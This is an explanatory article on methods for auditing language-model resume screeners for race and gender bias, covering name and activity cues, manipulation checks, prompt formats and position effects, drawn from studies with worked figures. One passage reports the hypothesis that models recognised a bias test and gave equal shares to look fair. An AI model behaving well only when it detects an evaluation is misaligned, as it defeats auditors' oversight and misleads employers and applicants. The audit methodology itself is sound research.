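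Such databases record human perceptions, and a language model may associate the same names with different groups. Testers can check this by asking the model which group each resume version suggests, which is called a manipulation check. Keita and colleagues ran one on four models, which recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions at least 98.5% of the time but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. The versions also listed affiliations and, for some groups, languages, so these figures don't show how well the names alone signalled each group. A model may also identify a group when asked but not use that information when scoring.

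Gender is usually easier to signal. For most first names, at least 95% of the people who have them are the same gender, according to the U.S. Census Bureau, but the Bureau's *Most Common First Names and Last Names in the 2020 Census* (2026) lists Harley, Emerson and Quinn as close to evenly split. American readers also tend to be less sure of the gender of Chinese and Indian names, so a smaller gender gap among resumes with Asian names could reflect a weaker signal rather than less bias. Keita and colleagues made gender explicit by adding "Mr.", "Mrs." or "Ms." and pronouns. "Mrs." also reveals that a woman is married, though this affected the salary estimates of only one of their five models, GPT-3.5.

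### One surname for everyone, or one for each group

Wilson and Caliskan gave every applicant the surname Williams. It is a common surname, and 47.68% of the people who have it are Black and 45.75% are White. Because the surname never changes, any score difference between versions must come from the first name.

Williams still signals race, even though it is evenly split between Black and White people. The census tables contain almost five White people for every Black person, so Black Americans are about five times as likely as White Americans to have the name. Suppose that one first name alone gives a 90% chance that the applicant is White, and another gives a 90% chance that the applicant is Black. If first names and surnames are unrelated within each race, adding Williams to both lowers the first chance to about 64% and raises the second to about 98%. The difference between the two versions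 in the chance of being Black shrinks from 80 percentage points to 62. Williams can't create a racial gap by itself, but it may make one harder to detect. A neutral surname would have the same racial mix as the population, about 17% Black if only these two groups count.

*Last Name Selection in Audit Studies* (Crabtree and Chykina, 2018) shows that the chance that someone with a given surname is of a particular race also depends on the racial make-up of the area where they live. By the same arithmetic as before, a person called Williams has about a 21% chance of being Black in a town that is 5% Black and 95% White, and about an 83% chance in a town that is half Black and half White. Testers should therefore give every version of a resume the same address, or none, and record any town names in the base resume.

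Keeping the surname constant works less well for Asian and Hispanic applicants, whose surnames often identify them better than their first names do. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Hispanic Surnames Rise in Popularity* (2017) reports that more than 98% of people named Xiong are Asian and more than 87% of people named Washington are Black. Few common surnames are as distinctively Black as Washington. When Crabtree and colleagues chose surnames for their 2023 database, they required at least 90% of a name's bearers to belong to the group for Asian and White names and 80% for Hispanic names, but only 45% for Black names.

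*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) matches surnames to racial groups and uses the same surname for the male and female versions within each group. Matching strengthens the racial signal, but a racial gap could then come from the first name, the surname or the combination. To separate these effects, a tester can add versions that mix first names and surnames from different groups, such as a distinctively Black first name with a surname held mostly by White people.

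Matched surnames also leave out many women who changed their name at marriage. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) found that about 13% of Asian women in the voter files of the same six Southern states shared a surname with a partner of another race. A tester could represent these women with an Asian first name and a surname such as Miller.

### How many names a test needs

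With only one or two names per group, a test can't distinguish the effect of the group from the effects of those particular names. A model might score Emily well because its training text contains many successful Emilys, and score Alison no differently from Lakisha. Testing the same names on more resumes doesn't solve this problem, because the effects of those particular names would still be present.

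The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose that the average scores of different names within a group vary with a standard deviation of σ points. If a tester draws *n* names at random for each of two groups, the choice of names alone gives the difference between the groups a standard error of

σ × √(2 / *n*).

If σ is 1 point, the standard error is 1.0 with two names per group, 0.32 with 20 and 0.06 with 500. A test with two names per group could not establish a real gap of half a point, even on a million resumes, but 20 names per group might be enough if the other sources of error were small. A gap of a tenth of a point would require hundreds of names per group.

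Counting full names can overstate variety. The 2023 database from Crabtree and colleagues has 100 full names for each of its four main groups, but each set combines just ten first names with ten surnames. Nghiem and colleagues use 40 first names for each combination of race and gender. Keita and colleagues use between 670 and 1,452 different full names per group and put none of them on more than 12 resumes, which protects well against one odd name dominating the result. Testers should report the number of first names and surnames separately and publish the average score for each name, so readers can see whether a gap appears across most names or only a few.

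### What a name carries besides race and gender

Names also suggest social class, which is hard to avoid because the names that signal race most clearly tend to signal class too. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that people were more likely to perceive names as Black if they were more often chosen by less educated Black mothers (such as DaShawn and Tanisha) than by highly educated ones (such as Jalen and Nia). A tester who keeps only the most recognisable Black names will therefore tend to select names from poorer families.

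*Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports surveys of Americans covering 1,000 full names. Respondents expected people with Black names to have less education and income than people with White or Asian names, and people with Hispanic names to have the least. Perceived class varied within each group, but most White names ranked above most Black names, so few White and Black names can be closely matched on perceived class.

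Butler and Homola (2017), however, found in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names* that what a name could signal about wealth and political resources did not predict which messages state legislators answered in an experiment. They measured these signals using public records. The finding is reassuring about that experiment, but such signals could still affect hiring. A name's real associations can differ from the ones people imagine, and education matters more to an employer than to a politician answering a letter.

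A resume states the applicant's education, which should leave less room for guessing. In one survey, Crabtree and colleagues told respondents what degree each named person had. An Ivy League degree made the gap in perceived class between Black and White names much smaller but did not close it. Testers can also use the 2023 database to choose names with similar ratings for education and income. Or they can include names of higher and lower perceived class in every racial group, which shows how much class matters without restricting the test to unusual names.

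Names can also make an applicant seem foreign. In the surveys behind the 2023 database, respondents were about 20 percentage points less likely to think someone was a US citizen if the name was Hispanic rather than White. They were more likely to think someone with an Asian surname was a citizen if the first name was English. A low score for Wei Li could therefore come from doubts about the right to work in the United States or about fluency in English. Stating work authorisation on every version of the resume would reduce doubts about the right to work, and scoring the same resume under the name Kevin Li would show how much the first name contributes.

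Some names appear far more often than others in the text used to train language models, which complicates these tests. Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black male names in Dolma, a large collection of training text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations. But a model that favoured common names of any kind would then seem to favour White applicants. Frequency can also affect gender comparisons, because the ten most common male names cover 16% of men, while the ten most common female names cover just under 8% of women. To separate the effects of race and frequency, a tester can match names on frequency or include rare White names. If a model scores rare names lower in every group, frequency is a more likely explanation than race.

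Rare names also tend to be split into more tokens, the words or pieces of words into which models divide text. A common name such as Emily is usually a single token, while a rarer name may take three or four. Keita and colleagues cite a 2023 study by An and Rudinger as evidence that the number of tokens in a name can change a model's results. If the developer publishes the model's tokenizer, the program that divides the text, a tester can choose names with the same number of tokens. For other models, the tester can only approximate this by matching names on frequency and spelling.

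Each of these remedies shrinks the list of usable names. Most readers will probably not recognise a name as Black if it is as common in text as Emily, takes one token and suggests a college-educated family. Testers therefore have to choose between names that are typical of applicants and names that differ in as little as possible besides race. Using a list of each kind would show whether the choice changes the result.

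### The objection to reading identity from names

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (Gautam et al., 2024) raises validity and ethical objections to associating names with race and gender in research on language technology. It argues that using names can systematically misclassify some groups and may not measure what the researcher intends, and that labelling people by their names can harm them or ignore how naming works in their culture.

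The objection is most serious when someone guesses the race of real people, as an employer might do to compare how often its software selects each group. Dasanaike tested a standard method that combines first name, surname and neighbourhood. It correctly classified 65% of Asian men but only 55% of Asian women, partly because some women had changed their surname when they married. An employer relying on this method could miss discrimination against the women it misclassified.

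Changing the name on a resume doesn't label any real applicant, so the tester only has to show that the name leads readers to think of a group. Nghiem and colleagues accordingly treat their racial labels as shorthand for what names signal. But if a name signals class or foreignness as strongly as race, the test doesn't measure what the tester intends. Name tests also reveal little about bias against people whom no name clearly signals, such as nonbinary applicants and most people of more than one race.

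## How are activities and affiliations used as signals?

A resume can suggest an applicant's race or gender without a name, for example through a committee seat in a Black engineers' society or an award for Hispanic students. Applicants have good reason to list these because they are also achievements, but some leave them out. In *Whitened Résumés*, Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016) interviewed Black and Asian students, some of whom described dropping or rewording ethnic activities and using a more White-sounding first name, which the researchers call whitening.

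The researchers then tested whether whitening a resume, or removing or altering its racial cues, leads to more callbacks. They answered 1,600 advertisements for entry-level jobs in 16 US metropolitan areas with resumes from invented Black and Asian applicants. Some resumes kept both the original first name and the ethnic activities, some whitened one of the two, and some whitened both. Black applicants got callbacks for 10% of the unwhitened resumes and about 25% of the fully whitened ones. For Asian applicants, the rates were 11.5% and 21%. Employers whose advertisements said they valued diversity treated unwhitened resumes no better than other employers did. These rates compare resumes that differ in both names and activities, so they don't show how much changing the activities alone helped.

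A test that changes only names therefore misses part of what real applicants disclose about their race or gender. It also misses bias that can remain when employers remove names before screening, since the activities usually stay on the resume.

### What a resume reveals after the name has gone

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, generated a resume with no name for each of 100 Singapore job advertisements, then added a short section on languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies. They wrote five versions of this section for each of eight groups: Chinese, Malay, Indian and Caucasian men and women. In one version for Indian men, for example, the candidate speaks Tamil and belongs to a cricket team.

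Language models could identify the groups almost perfectly. Tan and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of guesses that are right with the share of each group's members who are correctly identified. A perfect score is 1. The models scored between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for gender. Thirty-two working professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

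Gemini 3 Flash inferred ethnicity from the languages applicants listed and gender from the other details in the section. With only the languages left, it identified ethnicity about as well as before, but its F1 score fell to 0.13 when the languages were removed too. Its score for gender was 0.47 with languages alone and rose to 0.77 with school activities, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. An employer who wanted to hide gender would have to delete most of the section, which would also remove some evidence of the applicant's skills.

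### Ways to write an activity in

The smallest change to an activity is to reword a line already in the base resume, as FAIRE did when it changed "students" to "Black students". This works only if the resume has a suitable line, and many don't.

Most testers add new text instead. Keita and colleagues wrote one clause for each of their six groups and put it on every resume for that group. A reader can check a fixed clause easily, but any oddity in it affects thousands of resumes. The clause for Black applicants mentions the National Society of Black Engineers whether the applicant is an engineer or a chef. Parts of the clauses also read like notes to whoever was drafting the resume, such as "Local volunteer mentoring programs mentioned" in the one for White applicants.

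A language model can write activities that suit each resume. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) told Cohere's Command-R model that it was a professional of a given race and gender, and asked it to add awards, mentoring and clubs that reflected this identity. The results fit the job better than a fixed clause would, but the model may give one group more impressive activities than another.

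Adding a language has the same drawback, and it is easier to see. Keita and colleagues listed a second language on the resumes for their Arab, Asian and Hispanic groups but not for the other three, so half the groups had an extra skill.

Some researchers state identity outright. Keita and colleagues indicate gender with pronouns and honorifics, and they list a 2023 study by Salinas and colleagues that stated nationality and gender when asking models for job recommendations. This leaves little doubt about which group the tester meant. It is less realistic for race, which American applicants rarely state on a resume, and it may make the bias test easier for a model to detect.

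### Changing names and activities together

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether activities strengthen the effect of names. They used four embedding models to rank 525 generated resumes against job advertisements. For each advertisement, they took the highest-ranked resumes, such as the top five, and replaced each with its version for another group. Their measure, the exclusion rate, is the share of these resumes that then fell below the cutoff.

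Changing only the name excluded about 32% of the top resumes on average, for both race and gender. Also changing the activities raised that rate by the amounts below.

| Direction of the change | Increase in exclusion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Male to female | 9.4 |
| Female to male | 8.1 |
| White to Black | 16.4 |
| Black to White | 2.9 |

Much of the 32% has little to do with race or gender, because the rankings change after almost any edit. Seshadri and colleagues found similar exclusion rates when they replaced a name with another from the same group. In Mistral's mistral-embed, even replacing line breaks with spaces pushed 73% of the top five resumes out of the top five.

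Fragility explains the last two rows of the table less well. A random disturbance should exclude resumes about equally often in both directions, but adding activities increased exclusion more than five times as much when the change was from White to Black as when it was from Black to White. The models may have matched the Black versions to the jobs less well because of what the activities suggested about race, or because Command-R wrote less relevant activities for those versions.

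The published example shows how such differences arise. For a product manager called Heather Williams, Command-R added mentoring at Girls Who Code, membership of a women's business society and a role as co-founder of a club for women in technology. For Latoya Williams, it added mentoring at Black Girls Code, membership of a Black students' association and participation in a women's computing group. Only Heather was given a founding role, and her activities suggest that she is a woman but not that she is White.

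This study uses typos, line breaks and same-group names to show how unstable the rankings are, but none of these changes adds text about activities. Adding a section of awards and clubs with no demographic meaning would have shown how much exclusion comes simply from adding that kind of text.

Seshadri and colleagues also had six language models summarise the resumes, and compared the summaries on features such as length and positive tone. They found significant differences in up to 20% of their statistical tests for race and up to 3% for gender. The 20% is the share of tests that found an average difference in either direction, which could be tiny. It doesn't measure how many candidates a summary would describe less favourably, though the researchers treat it that way in their discussion.

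### An activity is also a qualification

A name is almost no evidence of whether someone can do a job, but an activity may show leadership, technical interest or experience with customers, which employers want a scorer to reward. If two versions of a resume list different activities, the difference in their scores combines the scorer's response to the race or gender the activities signal with its response to the activities' merits.

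The Singapore study shows how hard it is to separate the two. Tan and colleagues had 18 models choose between each resume with the added section and the same resume without it, counting a tie as half a win. The table lists each group's average win rate over all 100 jobs and how many of its ten versions include a rank or leadership title, such as captain or president, in the line on school activities.

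| Group | Versions with a rank or leadership title | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 7 of 10 | 63% |
| Caucasian | 3 of 10 | 60% |
| Malay | 0 of 10 | 59% |
| Indian | 1 of 10 | 58% |

The two groups with the most leadership titles won most often. Among Chinese men, whom the models favoured most, four of the five versions have such a title: hardware lead of a robotics club, sergeant in the cadet corps, basketball captain and president of a chess club. This could be a coincidence, since there are only four groups, but the models may have favoured leaders over members rather than Chinese applicants over Malay ones.

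Tan and colleagues argue that the activities' relevance to the jobs is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the groups ranked in a similar order in male-dominated, female-dominated and balanced occupations. This is a good answer to the worry that a robotics club helps mainly with engineering jobs, but it doesn't address leadership, which employers value in nearly every job.

Their second argument is stronger. They ran the comparison again with four models on resumes that added only a line listing languages, and the Chinese version won most often in all four. The gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 0.8 percentage points for a small Mistral model to 13.3 for GPT-5-mini. Leadership titles can't explain this because these resumes had none. But Mandarin is a useful skill in a country where about three-quarters of the population is Chinese, even if the advertisement doesn't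 ask for it. The Caucasian versions also list three languages each, while most of the others list two.

All four win rates in the table are above 50%, so models tended to prefer a resume with the extra section, whichever group it suggested. In the language test with GPT-5-mini, resumes for even the least successful group beat the unedited resume about 76% of the time. Tan and colleagues left the section out of the baseline because almost any hobby or language would carry some association of its own. As with FAIRE's unedited resumes, a win rate against this baseline therefore mixes the effect of the group with the effect of a longer resume.

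A drop in ranking can be easier to interpret than a rise. Keita and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Glazko and colleagues in which adding disability-related awards to an otherwise identical resume lowered GPT-4's ranking of it. An award should normally help an applicant, or at worst make no difference, so its merits are unlikely to explain the drop.

White applicants in the United States also have no natural counterpart to a Black engineers' society, a problem that FAIRE's "White students" illustrates. A society for White engineers would suggest extreme politics, and a general engineering society doesn't suggest any race.

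### Separating the name line from the wording

The same difficulty affects descriptions of an applicant's character. Keita and colleagues built each of their twelve versions from a name line (name, honorific and pronouns), an affiliation clause, and several phrases that a language model had generated to sound typical of a man or a woman. A male version might open by calling the applicant "decisive", and the matching female version "empathetic". Each version also has a sentence of praise from colleagues and a leadership phrase, which could describe a man as a board committee chair, business leader, senior manager or technical lead, and a woman as a business leader, people manager, project director or team lead.

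Five models estimated each applicant's salary: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. All are old or small by the standards of late 2026. Each model answered once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior human resources expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was $756 to $2,715 (0.98% to 2.82%) higher for the male versions than for the female versions.

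The male average was also higher within each of the six racial groups. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because the male and female wording came from the same lists for every race, so a gap caused by the wording would appear in all six groups. The affiliation clause can't have caused the gap, since men and women of the same group shared it.

To find out how much the wording mattered, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the resumes and made two new mixtures: a male name line with female wording, and a female name line with male wording. With the original versions, this gives a 2×2 design. Write *S*(M, m) for the average salary with a male name line and male wording, *S*(M, f) for a male name line and female wording, and so on. The effect of the name line is the average gap between male and female name lines when the wording is the same:

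*N* = ½ [*S*(M, m) − *S*(F, m)] + ½ [*S*(M, f) − *S*(F, f)].

The effect of the wording is the average gap between male and female wording when the name line is the same:

*W* = ½ [*S*(M, m) − *S*(M, f)] + ½ [*S*(F, m) − *S*(F, f)].

Adding the two cancels the mixed versions and leaves *S*(M, m) − *S*(F, f), the gap between the original male and female versions. The design therefore splits the whole gap into two parts.

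The experiment used White and Black versions. It used only four models because OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5. Each effect in the table is a percentage of the average salary for the original female versions. The last column is blank where the name line had no statistically detectable effect.

| Model and role | Name line | Wording | Total gap | Name line's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, recruiter | −0.41 | +1.03 | +0.62 | |
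| DeepSeek, recruiter | +1.47 | +1.03 | +2.50 | 59% |
| Llama, recruiter | +1.33 | +2.34 | +3.67 | 36% |
| Mistral, recruiter | +1.19 | +2.48 | +3.67 | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini, senior expert | −0.19 | +1.49 | +1.29 | |
| DeepSeek, senior expert | +0.45 | +1.51 | +1.96 | |
| Llama, senior expert | +1.99 | +1.68 | +3.67 | 54% |
| Mistral, senior expert | +0.47 | +2.85 | +3.32 | |

Adding up all eight rows, the name line accounts for about 30% of the total gap and the wording for about 70%. The wording had a detectable effect in every row, while the name line had a detectable effect in only four of them. In those four, the name line accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, but that range is too high for the experiment as a whole because these rows have the largest estimates for the name line.

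The 30% is the better evidence of gender bias, since only the name, honorific and pronouns changed in those comparisons. The 70% is harder to judge because paying someone less for being "empathetic" rather than "decisive" might reflect a stereotype, but a board committee chair probably earns more than a team lead. In the main study, the gap was $448 to $1,525 wider in five of the ten combinations when the male version said "senior manager" instead of "business leader". The 2×2 design changes all the wording together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from such differences in seniority.

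Keita and colleagues also found that wording added to a resume can reappear in a model's output and be mistaken for the model's own stereotype. They asked models for a short recommendation of each applicant, and every model used a larger share of warm adjectives for the female versions. In the recruiter role, the difference was between 1.0 and 2.3 percentage points. When they removed from both recommendations every adjective that appeared in only one of the two resumes, the difference shrank to between 0 and 1.3 points. It was no longer significant for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral, which had mostly repeated words from the resumes.

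### Checking that the model recognises the group

Keita and colleagues checked their manipulation by showing the four models 504 of their resume versions, first in full and then with only the name and honorific. The models could answer "cannot tell". The table shows how often the models named the intended group.

| Intended group | From the full resume | From the name and honorific |
|---|---|---|
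| Arab | 100% | 94% |
| Hispanic | 100% | 84% |
| Asian | 99% | 81% |
| Black | 98.5% | 46% |
| Native American | 48% | 42% |
| White | 8% | 30% |

The affiliation clause made the most difference for Black applicants, whose names alone were ambiguous more than half the time. This may be partly because about 40% of the Black versions had a surname, such as Johnson, that also appeared on White versions. The clause hardly helped for Native American applicants, although it mentions tribal colleges and reservation projects. For these applicants, 46% of the models' answers were that the group couldn't be determined, but when the models did name a group, it was correct 90% of the time.

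The models identified White applicants' race less often from the full resume than from the name alone. The bland activities on these resumes seem to have made the models less likely to guess. Any gap between the Black and White versions in this study is therefore between applicants the models recognised as Black and applicants whose race they usually did not name. A model that answers "cannot tell" may still treat the applicant as White by default, which the check can't detect.

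In the salary results for race, averaged over the models, Asian versions ranked highest. White and Native American versions ranked lowest, and these were the two groups that the models most often failed to recognise. The models may have favoured applicants who clearly belonged to a minority, or they may have valued the languages and international experience mentioned in some of the other groups' clauses. Keita and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the differences to race alone.

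Recognition rates also depend on how the tester words the prompt. Tan and colleagues told their models to make a best guess "based on stereotypes" and to answer "unsure" only if a resume contained no clues. This pushes models towards naming a group, which may partly explain why their rates were so high.

### Making the comparison fairer

A tester can remove many differences in merit by writing every activity from the same template, with the same role, dates and achievement, and changing only the word that names the group. A placebo perturbation uses the same template but names no group.

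| Added line | Average score |
|---|---|
| none | 70 |
| Treasurer, Accounting Students' Association | 75 |
| Treasurer, Hispanic Accounting Students' Association | 74 |
| Treasurer, Black Accounting Students' Association | 72 |

Being treasurer of a Black association adds 2 points to the score of the resume with no added line, while the placebo adds 5. The model therefore scores the Black association's treasurer 3 points lower for the same experience. A tester who used only the resume with no added line as the baseline might conclude that the model favours Black applicants.

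Testers can also use the placebo instead of inventing a White counterpart to a Black association. They then measure what a Black applicant would gain by leaving out the word "Black", which is the choice that students in the whitening study faced. This doesn't show how the model treats White applicants. To compare the groups directly, a tester could use heritage societies, such as an Italian American and a Chinese American one, though these suggest a particular ancestry rather than a race as a whole.

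Activities written from the same template can still differ. A reader may assume that a Black accounting association is smaller than a general one, or harder to get into. Using many activities and several placebos keeps the result from depending on one unusual club. The tester can also ask people to rate how relevant and prestigious each activity seems, and replace activities whose ratings differ too much.

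Testers can also vary the applicant's role. If they list each association once with the applicant as an ordinary member and once as president, they can measure how many points the title adds and whether it adds the same number in each association. Whether the title adds any points also shows if the scorer rewards experience at all. If the title added 4 points in a general association and 1 in a Black one, that would be strong evidence of unequal treatment, because the achievement is the same.

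The name should stay the same, or be left out, while the activities change. To study both, a tester can use the 2×2 design, which pairs each name with each activity. Some pairings will look odd, such as a man in a women's engineering society, and the mismatch itself may affect the model's score.

Manipulation checks are most useful before the main test, when the tester can still rewrite cues that models fail to recognise. Dropping resume versions with unrecognised cues afterwards would leave different base resumes in each group and undo the matching. The check needs to be a separate request from the scoring, so that a question about race doesn't influence the score. It should also cover the placebo, since a line meant to suggest no group may still suggest one.

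## Does the way the model is asked change the result?

After preparing resumes that differ only in a name or an activity, a tester must decide whether to ask the model for a score, a yes or no, a ranking, or a choice between two candidates. This decision can determine whether the same resumes reveal no bias or a clear preference. Much of this variation is arithmetic, since a small difference between two candidates can disappear in one format and decide the outcome in another.

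### Scores, cutoffs and coarse scales

In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) compared formats using resume edits that should change the judgement. For each of 14 jobs in India, they prepared a resume with all the required qualifications, plus variants with up to three of them missing or up to three extra. Four open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each version 20 times. The table shows for how many of the 14 jobs the average judgement fell when the resume lacked one required qualification.

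| Model | Yes or no | 1–5 scale | 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 1 | 9 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7 | 13 | 11 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10 | 11 | 14 |

When the resume lost three required qualifications, the average score on the 0–100 scale fell for at least 13 jobs with every model, while the share of yes answers fell for as few as two. This comparison makes the scale look slightly better than it is, because an average of 20 scores nearly always moves a little, and chance alone would lower it about half the time.

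MiniMax gave a backend software engineer's original resume an average score of 72.0. The average fell to 59.5 without three required skills and rose to 81.2 with three extra ones, yet the model answered yes to every version every time. A yes-or-no test would therefore have missed the effect of a name that lowered this applicant's score by five points. Roy and colleagues found that the score cutoff that best matched each model's yes-or-no answers was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two models. A score of 60 therefore usually goes with a yes from MiniMax or Nemotron and a no from the other two.

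A 1–5 scale has a milder version of the same problem. *On Psychology of AI* (2025) tested whether the order of adjectives in a description matters, and ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both versions of a candidate the same rating. Suppose a name adds 0.1 to a model's underlying assessment, and the model rounds to a whole number. If the assessments are spread evenly, the name pushes one resume in ten over a rounding boundary, and that resume gains a full point. The average gain is still 0.1, but because so few ratings change, the tester needs many resumes to detect it. If the assessments for nearly all resumes are close to 4, the name changes almost no ratings.

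The temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, can have a similar effect. A model computes a number *z* for each possible answer, and at temperature *T* it gives answer *i* the probability

P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*).

As the temperature *T* approaches 0, the probability of the model's most likely answer approaches 100%. Suppose that at temperature 1 a resume has a 55% chance of scoring 4 and a 45% chance of scoring 3 under one name, and chances of 51% and 49% under another. Over many repeats, the averages would be 3.55 and 3.51, a difference of 0.04. At temperature 0, the model would score the resume 4 under both names, and the difference would disappear. If the chances under the second name were 49% and 51% instead, the difference would be 0.06 at temperature 1 and a full point at temperature 0.

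Many testers set the temperature to 0 to make their results easier to reproduce. Answers can still vary a little between requests, so Roy and colleagues repeated their requests. But repeating a request at temperature 0 doesn't reveal the probability the model gives each possible answer, so a tester who uses this setting needs many different resumes.

### Choosing between two candidates

Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same occupation, one with a woman's name and one with a man's, and asked which candidate was more qualified. Language models had written the CVs and job descriptions, which covered 70 occupations. The tested models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which are now old.

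Rozado showed each pair of CVs twice, in separate sessions, and swapped the man's and woman's names the second time. A model that always picked the first CV, or always picked the better one, would therefore pick one woman and one man, so neither tendency could create a gender gap.

In 30,690 valid answers, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and all 22 favoured women by a statistically significant margin. The models also picked the first-listed candidate 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 favoured whoever was listed first.

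These two figures are enough to work out how the effects combine. Let *p* be the share of women picked when the woman comes first, and *q* the share when she comes second. Each happened in half the sessions, so

(*p* + *q*) / 2 = 0.569 and (*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 0.635,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.70 and *q* ≈ 0.43. The models picked a woman listed first about 70% of the time and a woman listed second about 43% of the time. A tester who always put the man first would have reported a preference for men.

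When the models rated the same CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, the gender gap nearly vanished. Women's ratings were 0.09 standard deviations higher, and no single model's gap was significant. If the ratings followed a bell curve and each model always chose the higher-rated candidate, a gap of that size would give women about 52.5% of the choices. The rating gap therefore accounts for little more than a third of the preference for women in the paired test. The rest may come from near-ties, in which the model has to pick someone and even a slight preference for women's names decides the choice.

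The two CVs in this experiment were usually similar in quality, so many of the choices were close. In a pool with strong and weak applicants, more choices would depend on qualifications and fewer on names. Rozado points out that finalists for a job are often closely matched, so the paired test may be a better guide to the last stage of hiring than to the first.

The way gender was signalled also affected the results. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the share of women picked to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, the models picked A 52.3% of the time. Alternating the labels between men and women removed the gender gap, so the models had been responding to the letter rather than to gender. Rozado also set the temperature randomly between 0 and 1 for each pair and found no significant link between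 temperature and the preference for women.

### Position effects and ties

Some models favour candidates who appear later in the prompt. In the paired comparisons by Roy and colleagues, all four models were more likely to pick the better-qualified candidate when that resume came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. When the prompt contained four resumes, the strongest resume did best when it was listed last.

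Position effects have been reported since at least 2024, and they also occur outside hiring. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose differently when the same candidates appeared in another order. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four models compared pairs of text summaries, and reversing the order changed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model.

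Because the direction of the position effect varies, a tester can't correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount and has to balance the order of the resumes. A pair needs only two orders. Roy and colleagues used all 24 possible orders of four resumes, but four rotations are enough to put every resume in every place once. Balancing keeps position from skewing the comparison between groups, but an employer who runs each comparison once will still favour some applicants because of where they appear in the list.

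Testers can also let the model call a tie. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt that accepts "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN". Without that option, a model choosing between two resumes with identical qualifications can only go by the names, the order or chance. The drawback is that the model might always abstain, and then the test can't detect a preference that would affect less evenly matched candidates.

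### A bias that seemed to reverse

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) tested whether the format of the request alone could change the direction of a bias, using charity appeals rather than resumes. Fourteen models judged 600 appeals for help with medical costs, rent or education, and the names suggested the claimants' race and gender. The models rated appeals one at a time from 1 to 5, ranked them in groups, or divided $10,000 among them.

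In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than white claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants came 0.067 places behind white claimants, and Black claimants showed no detectable gap. The clearest reversal was for Asian claimants, but it was small, since a gap of 0.067 places is equivalent to dropping one place in one list out of 15.

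The contrast was sharper when the models divided the money. When the appeals were identical except for the names, the typical model gave everyone the same amount every time. When each name came with a different story, equal splits almost disappeared for groups that varied by race, and the average gap between white and other claimants rose from $36 to $121. Lukk concludes that tests with identical texts understate bias. But some of the increase may be noise. The dollar figures average the absolute size of each model's gap, so chance gaps in opposite directions don't cancel, and chance can produce larger gaps once the amounts vary.

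Lukk offers three explanations for the equal splits. The models may have recognised a bias test and behaved well, the prompts may have resembled bias tests in the models' training data, or equal shares may be the right answer when the appeals are the same. Lukk supports the first two by noting that the models rarely split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the reason for the person's hardship. But that reason could reasonably affect who should get the money, so a better comparison would vary an irrelevant detail that has nothing to do with race or gender.

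### The same test with job applicants

Vohra and Ravikiran made that comparison in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (September 2026) and looked for Lukk's reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3.5-397B. Each field had 12 base profiles. The only demographic cue was a full name, taken from the 40 Lukk had used, with five names for each combination of four racial groups and two genders.

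The models rated each profile from 1 to 5, gave a yes-or-no decision, and ranked profiles in bundles of four, with ties allowed. The prompts didn't describe an employer or warn against bias, and they asked for numbers without explanations.

Vohra and Ravikiran planned 36 contrasts. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with white ones, and women with men. None was significant after a correction for the number of tests. The table gives the hiring results for Black applicants, where a positive number means they did better than white applicants.

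| Format | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 points | +0.002 to +0.092 |
| Yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to +0.2 |
| Ranking of four | +0.03 places | −0.15 to +0.20 |

The main test, fixed in advance, was whether Black applicants did better in ratings than in rankings. The difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to +0.17. This is no sign of a reversal, but the interval is wide enough to include one as large as Lukk's.

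The order of the candidates seemed to matter at least as much as their race or gender. Being first in a bundle improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049. The position effect may not actually be larger, because the interval for the difference between the two effects includes zero.

### Do models recognise the test?

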